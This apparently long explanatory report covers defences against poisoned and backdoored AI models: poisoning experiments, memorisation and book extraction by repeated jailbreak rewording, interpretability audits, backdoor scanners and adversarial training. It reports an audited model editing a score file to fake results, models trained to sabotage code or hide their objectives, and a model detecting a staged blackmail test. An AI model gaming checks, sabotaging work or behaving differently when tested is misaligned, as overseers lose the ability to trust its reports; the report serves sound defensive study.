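Safety training directly discourages the model from answering harmful requests, which may be why that backdoor was the one that disappeared. The preference for a product or a false fact is more worrying in one way, because it can affect every user who asks about the subject.

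The gibberish attack survived even at 0.001% of the data, which is a million tokens, or about 2.4 times as many as in the 250 documents. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used differently written documents, but it suggests that a few hundred documents could plausibly affect a finished chatbot if the planted behaviour is simple enough.

Attackers may also reach the post-training data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained on 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) planted a backdoor that worked on over 90% of prompts containing the trigger and on almost none without it. In models of three sizes, later DPO training on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. This repair depends on the DPO data being clean, and an attacker who can also reach that data may swap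 the preferred and rejected answers wherever the trigger appears.

The developer can't confirm that such a repair worked through ordinary testing. Zhang and colleagues found that models poisoned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger wrote as normally as clean models when the trigger was absent, and a developer doesn't know the trigger. Finding a planted backdoor usually means looking inside the model.

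### LAION-5B: a flaw found after training

Screening checks the contents of a dataset, either by comparing files with lists of known illegal material or by using classifiers to guess what the files show. LAION filtered its collection before releasing it but still warned users that it was "uncurated".

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the LAION-5B dataset contained child sexual abuse images. Developers had used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) compared fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. He also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures to find further candidates, which outside organisations verified. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) put the total at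 more than 3,200 suspected images in the Associated Press report *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. The Stanford team did not view the images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. LAION took its datasets offline at once.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August under the title *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*. Child-protection organisations had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied others. LAION removed 2,236 links that matched. It didn't have to open any of them, because it had already hashed the whole collection in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, after the work by Carlini and colleagues. It also removed tens of millions of other links, so people with an old copy can compare the two versions and delete the difference without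 learning which links led to abuse images.

LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound, since many of them were probably dead. But the bound covers only material on the lists. An exact hash misses a resized copy, and no list includes an image that nobody has reported. LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommended that anyone assembling a dataset from the web also use such lists.

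Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. A model's weights contain no separate entry for each picture that someone could delete along with the link. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) recounts the Stanford report's recommendation that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". The older version of Stable Diffusion that most concerned Thiel remained on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for another eight months. The company Runway withdrew it the day before the cleaned dataset came out, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

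By then, withdrawing the model could only slow its spread, because many people had it on their own computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had told the Associated Press. A case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) that November found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in the dark-web communities devoted to such images.

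It isn't clear how much of this came from the abuse images in the dataset. The same model had also trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, and researchers had assumed that image generators combined the two. Many of the versions in use had also received further training. Removing the illegal pictures beforehand might therefore not have been enough. Later versions of Stable Diffusion, whose developer says it filters the training data, made harmful images much harder to produce. Google built its Imagen generator partly on a LAION dataset. It audited the data, found pornography and racist slurs, and decided in 2022 not to release the model.

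### What a model can reproduce

The last check is whether the trained model has memorised any of its training text. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode it, and extraction means getting the model to produce the passage. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and succeeds if the model continues with exactly the other 50. Developers can also put a canary, a made-up string that exists nowhere else, into the training data and later test whether the model completes it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists canary tests alongside removing duplicates, which helps because models are more likely to memorise repeated text.

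A model may complete a stock phrase correctly just because the phrase is predictable, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes running the same test on similar text from outside the training data. A passage counts as extracted only if the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone would explain. A model may also have memorised text that testers fail to extract, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out.

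Post-training makes memorised training text harder to extract but doesn't remove it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat one word endlessly, it eventually stopped writing in its usual chatbot style, and a small fraction of what followed came word for word from the pretraining data. ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that discusses the work.

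Later work turned to extracting whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and kept asking for more. When a model refused, they tried random misspellings and rearrangements of the request until one worked. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered, counting only long, nearly exact passages.

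| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. The choice of books also favoured success, because Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, was known to have memorised most of them heavily. Even so, most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently. But when the developers' 90-day notice period ended in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems.

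*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and later Llama models had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers had expected in the worst case. Memorisation can also spoil other tests. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

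Fine-tuning can make a model output memorised text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning weakened ChatGPT's safeguards and led it to output pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. The paper describes it as very plausible that the same method would reveal far more memorised text in leading models, but this is still a conjecture. In any case, a developer who lets customers fine-tune a model should repeat the extraction tests on the fine-tuned copies.

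Image generators also memorise training data. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a search that generated many pictures from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and flagged likely copies. It recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including photographs of identifiable people. That is a tiny fraction of the billions of pictures in a collection like LAION-5B, but it includes only what one search found. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) shows that ordinary prompts can also reproduce memorised pictures, so testers need to try everyday requests as well as attacks.

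## Looking inside a trained model for flaws and hidden behaviour

A backdoor that ordinary testing misses must still be somewhere in the weights, so it makes sense to look for it there. Researchers have better tools for this than they had a few years ago, but they still can't read a model's weights the way they can read source code.

### Why nobody can review weights line by line

When a model processes text, its weights turn each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Each position in the list is called a neuron. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so a reviewer cannot count on finding a single "lie to the user" neuron to watch. One likely reason is superposition, which means that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept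 over many of them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model needs three concepts. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, adds up the results and treats any negative total as zero. If only B is present, the check for B gives 1, and the checks for A and C give −0.5, which counts as zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three concepts, as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three, and a reviewer who sees it at −0.5 can't tell B from C. Real layers have room for far more directions that are almost perpendicular.

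### Separating the concepts

To undo the overlap, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a lot of text and record the activations x at one layer.
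2. For each of a very large number of "features", compute a strength fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).
3. Rebuild the activations from the features as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i.
4. Adjust all these numbers to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second penalises using many features at once.
5. Name each feature after the texts that activate it most, then turn it up or down to see whether the model's output changes as the name would predict.

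The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. Other features responded to security flaws in code, backdoors and deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into a deception feature, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

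The features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations of one layer in the middle of the model. The share of the model's behaviour they explained could be different, because a small part of the activations can decide an answer. Rarer concepts also needed larger autoencoders before they had their own features, which makes backdoors harder to find with this method. A behaviour that depends on a secret trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the autoencoder's error.

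### Tracing a computation

Ameisen and colleagues tried to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't reveal. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and usually a second part, which processes the information at each token. The researchers trained a set of features to imitate the second part and put them in its place. With the best replacement, a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

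To study a single prompt, researchers add back the part of the model's computation that the features fail to reproduce and hold the attention pattern fixed, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, draw the result as a graph and remove the minor features. This typically cuts the graph to a tenth of its size and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting that word's first letter.

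A replacement model can reach the right answer in a different way from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graph's predictions by changing individual features in the original model. The original model generally responded as predicted, with some deviations.

A trimmed graph still often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. It covers only one token of one prompt, so a reviewer can trace a backdoor this way only if they already have a prompt that activates it. The graph also doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another, and triggers markedly affect attention.

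### Weak results on a practical task

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders help with a job that somebody actually wants done. The job was to spot harmful intent in prompts, including prompts wrapped in jailbreaks that were absent from the training examples. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. (Developers also use such probes as live filters.)

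The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders because of these results.

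Other tests have been similarly discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. Smith and colleagues did find their autoencoder useful for spotting formatting quirks that gave away the answers in their datasets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

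A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and a reviewer looking for an unknown behaviour has none. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains the conflicting results on sparse autoencoders, which may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. If this is right, sparse autoencoders should do well in audits.

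### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during post-training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Four teams are too few to tell whether the data or the auditors' skill made the difference, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model without its training data has to audit it without such samples, as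 the failed team did.

People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Using two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, they produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

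| Tools given to the agent | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. They did well only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for them, and did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

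Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They did help in one group of models with a bias against AI regulation, where the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. This supports the idea that they can reveal unknown behaviours, but tools that need less compute were better at this too. In the same models, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs when it could choose the first words of the model's answer.

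The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might well do better. Honesty steering did harm because the altered models produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued.

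The models that were hardest to audit learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained with explicit penalties for confessing to it. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real flaws could be even harder to find than these deliberately trained ones, because fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave unusually clear traces.

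### Reading words that the model has not written

One of the tools that gave little help was the logit lens, which takes activations from a middle layer and converts them to words as if they came from the last layer. In July 2026, a few months after the audit benchmark came out, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented an improved version called the Jacobian lens. It corrects for the changes that the remaining layers would make. For each layer ℓ they compute

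J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t. The derivative measures how a small change there would affect the last layer at the same token or a later one, t′. They average it over the tokens of a thousand prompts. Multiplying a model's current activations by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The top of the list shows which words the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

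Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives evidence that these patterns affect the model's answers. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the lens before the model answers 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

Several of the cases would interest a security reviewer:

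- When Claude read search results containing a prompt injection, the lens showed "injection" and "fake".
- In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to improve. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.
- A model that researchers had trained to sabotage code showed "secretly" and "fraud" on ordinary coding requests, even where its code looked unremarkable. An unmodified model showed nothing of the kind.
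- In a staged test that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never attempts blackmail in this test, but with those patterns switched off it sometimes did.

The blackmail case is probably the most useful, because it gives reviewers a way to check whether a model's good behaviour in a test depends on signs that it is being tested. The lens can also give auditors leads, and Anthropic has released code for running it on open-weight models.

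However, a model can still have hidden flaws when the lens shows no suspicious words. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed these patterns, Claude could no longer reason in several steps but still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named the language of a Spanish passage as French but continued the passage in Spanish. A backdoor that worked as automatically as this continuation might not appear in the lens's output.

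### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them away. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. But in the poisoning experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary safety training removed one planted behaviour, so whether a backdoor persists depends on the backdoor and how the attacker planted it.

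It is easier to notice such a backdoor in action than to find it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites linear probes that detected when these models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one, was above 99%. The probes worked even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. But they work only after somebody has used the trigger, which is too late for a review before release.

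A reviewer who knows the trigger may still not know what to remove from the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse-autoencoder features separated the triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. Suppressing other features in the activations passed between layers could stop the switch.

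### Scanning open-weight models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing what triggers it or what it does. The scanner relies on three patterns. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. A trigger draws the model's attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. Incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact text.

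The scanner first feeds the model the markers that normally open a chat, which can lead the model to reproduce pieces of the poisoned data. It then picks out suspicious strings, scores them on the three regularities and returns a ranked list. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code in varying ways.

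Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. Even a much lower rate matters when scanning a public library of models. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it will flag about eleven clean models for every backdoored one it catches.

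The scanner also depends on the model leaking the poisoned data it was trained on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The paper did not test Microsoft's whole scanner, but the result suggests that an attacker can avoid detection by using a style or a subject as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

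Another approach looks for backdoors without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The two models were tiny by current standards, and one had 360 million parameters. The method also weakened when the attacker trained the model to defeat it. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but other tokens outranked it overall.

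*TokenScanner* (2026) checks for backdoors in LoRAs, small add-on files of weights that people share to give an image generator a new style or subject. It raised no false alarms on sets of 120 clean files trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones. Most fragments of a trigger, and words close to it in meaning or form, also set off the backdoor. Microsoft found that backdoors in text models also respond to inexact triggers.

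### When no efficient test can find the backdoor

All these scanners look for traces that attackers have so far left behind. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker has to leave any. Their attacker is a company that a client, such as a bank, pays to train a classifier. The company delivers the classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get whatever answer it wants by slightly changing any input, for example by altering the last digits in a loan application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

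They proved that such backdoors exist in three settings. Each proof relies on an unproven assumption from cryptography or complexity theory that most specialists believe.

| Models covered | What the inspector has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to any inputs the inspector chooses, but no view of the weights | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights | Everything, including the weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
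| Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random first-layer weights | The same | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |

The construction that works for any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a small checking routine to the classifier. The routine treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it changes the classifier's answer only if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An inspector who can see the weights may notice the routine, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

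In the two kinds of simple network, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look random to any efficient test but contain the key. These backdoors are easier to steal, because anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on other inputs.

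The theorem does not show that backdoors in large language models are undetectable to someone who has the weights. The stronger result covers two networks whose random first layer is never trained, while language models train every layer by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The theorem also assumes an attacker who controls the training, rather than one who can only plant web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a backdoor made by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, so the scanners' successes don't contradict the theorem.

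The result for any classifier matters more immediately, because a buyer who can only send queries cannot rule out a backdoor by testing. Some further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the gradient of any training objective is zero, which means further gradient descent does not change the network.

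### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client could require proof that the company trained the model as agreed. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those is enough to plant hidden behaviour. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that does not change the training. The client adds random noise to many copies of each input and averages the classifier's answers. If the attacker's change is much smaller than the noise, the original and altered inputs get nearly the same answer, even if the classifier has a backdoor. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses a larger change, as long as nobody will notice the change.

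Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took this further and showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor provably without detecting it. Their methods need only the model's answers, and they draw on an older idea called random self-reducibility, in which you work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Then, for any random number r,

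f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To get the answer for a suspicious input x, the client picks a random r and queries the model on x + r and r instead. Each query on its own is completely random, so the attacker's x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the calculation fails at most 2% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes failure even rarer.

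The guarantee depends on a property of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control, so it holds however well he hid the backdoor. But the client has to know that the correct answers have this property, and it is hard to see what would correspond to the linear rule for a request to summarise a contract or write a program.

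## Hardening a model by further training

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues could correct a model's answers from outside only because they knew a rule that the correct answers follow. Without such a rule, a developer has to change the weights, usually by training the model on attacks. Researchers have done this longest with image classifiers, where success is easy to measure.

### One step of adversarial training

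Adversarial training uses the min-max objective given earlier, in which the developer minimises the average of the worst errors an attacker can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as two nested problems. The inner one is the attacker's, to find the change η that most increases the error on picture x. The outer one is the developer's, to find weights θ that keep even that error small. They worked partly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One training step goes like this:

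1. Take a batch of pictures and change each one randomly within the limit.
2. Compute how the error depends on each colour value, and move every value by 2 in the direction that increases the error.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Update the weights as in ordinary training, using the altered pictures with their correct labels.

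The weights have now changed, so the program has to generate new attacks for the next batch. A theorem by John Danskin shows that if η is the worst change, adjusting the weights to reduce the error at η also reduces the worst-case error. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the error under attack still fell steadily.

A search of seven small moves is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and reached almost the same error every time. They concluded that other attacks based on gradients would not do much better. Networks trained instead with large changes from Goodfellow's weaker, one-step attack learned to handle that narrow set of changes but failed against the longer search.

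Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary pictures gave every picture the same label after being trained against the strong attack.

### What image classifiers have gained

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The large network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of them correctly, and its robust accuracy was 45.8% under their strongest attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every entry, lists their method at 87.14% on unaltered pictures and 44.04% under attack. An ordinarily trained network there scores 94.78% and 0.0%.

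In April 2026 the leader was still a network from 2024, with 93.68% ordinary and 73.71% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy had risen by about 30 points since 2017, and ordinary accuracy had risen too. Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, the leader on RobustBench has 75.22% ordinary and 42.66% robust accuracy.

These figures apply only to changes within the agreed limit. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network resisted changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply when changes were slightly larger. The figures are also upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them.

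The leading networks are robust because they were exposed to attacks throughout their training. The leaderboards also show results for three networks to which researchers added an extra operation after training, to make them more robust. All three seemed to improve under the standard attacks, with the best rising from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that worked around the new operation lowered that score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's, and the other two also ended up below their originals.

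### The price of the remaining errors

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) points out that the method is hard to scale up because generating attacks during training takes a lot of computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that a training step with a ten-move attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary step. Hardened networks also need more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the record-holding networks are also trained on artificial pictures made by image generators, up to 300 million of them.

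Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the current leader, wanted to know whether more of everything would finish the job. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted the error to a formula:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs. The same study's record-setting network needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

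An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor, and it assumes today's training methods and network designs. But it is strong evidence against waiting for bigger computers, especially since CIFAR-10 is far simpler than anything a large model does.

People don't classify all the altered pictures correctly either. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures (out of 10,000) that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would get all the others right, their accuracy would be about 90%. In 727 cases the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Some pictures labelled "horse", for example, now looked like another animal. Without those 727 pictures, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. The gap is about 17 points whether or not they are included, although three people who work on the subject are a small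 and unusual sample.

### Why it needs so much data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues offered one explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Suppose each input has 10,000 values, and each value is shifted by 1 in the direction of the correct label but carries random noise of size 5. A linear classifier with weights copied from a single labelled example can classify over 99.9% of new inputs correctly, because the noise mostly cancels out across so many values.

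An attacker who can shift each value by 0.5 gains 0.5 × Σ|wᵢ|, as in the linear case described earlier, and noise in the weights makes that sum larger. When the weights come from a single example, the correct label leads by 10,000 on average, but the attacker can take away about 20,000, so almost every answer is wrong. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise, so the attacker can take away only about 7,500, and accuracy under attack rises to about 99.6%.

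Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in their model, every learning method needs more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. A single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. Photographs are much more complicated than this model, but the leaderboard results fit it, since the biggest gains have come with more training pictures.

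### The disputed trade-off with accuracy

Hardened networks usually do worse on ordinary pictures, and the papers that present them seldom report by how much. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 hardened networks from RobustBench with published results for ordinary ones. The last column of the table includes only the hardened networks for which he had the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design.

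| Pictures | Average ordinary accuracy of hardened networks | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (large photographs, with half the permitted change) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem where it is. Each input has one strong clue, which points to the correct label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. It also has many weak clues, each barely better than chance. Together the weak clues give over 99% accuracy, but a small shift to each of them makes them all point the wrong way. For this problem, they proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of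 δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × 0.95/0.05 = 19δ.

A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

The main reply is that real pictures aren't like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between pictures of different classes in the standard datasets and found them to be well over twice the change an attacker may make. An attacker therefore can't turn two such pictures into the same picture, and a classifier could in principle get every altered version right. People also recognise most altered pictures without becoming worse at ordinary ones.

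The history of the leaderboard supports the reply, since robust and ordinary accuracy rose together on CIFAR-10, which could not have happened if the trade-off were a fixed law for photographs. But a developer choosing a network today must still accept most of the loss in ordinary accuracy shown in Bunzel's table, even if that loss is avoidable in principle.

### Smooth fitting needs many parameters

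A robust classifier has to be smooth, meaning that its output can't change much when the input changes slightly. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, worked out how many parameters this takes. A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n training points. To fit them smoothly, when each point has d values, it needs roughly n × d. With p parameters, the steepest slope of the fitted function is at least about

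√(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters has many times more than it needs to fit those pictures, but nd/p would be about 100, so the steepest slope would be at least about 10. A small change to a picture could then move the output about ten times as far as in a smooth fit.

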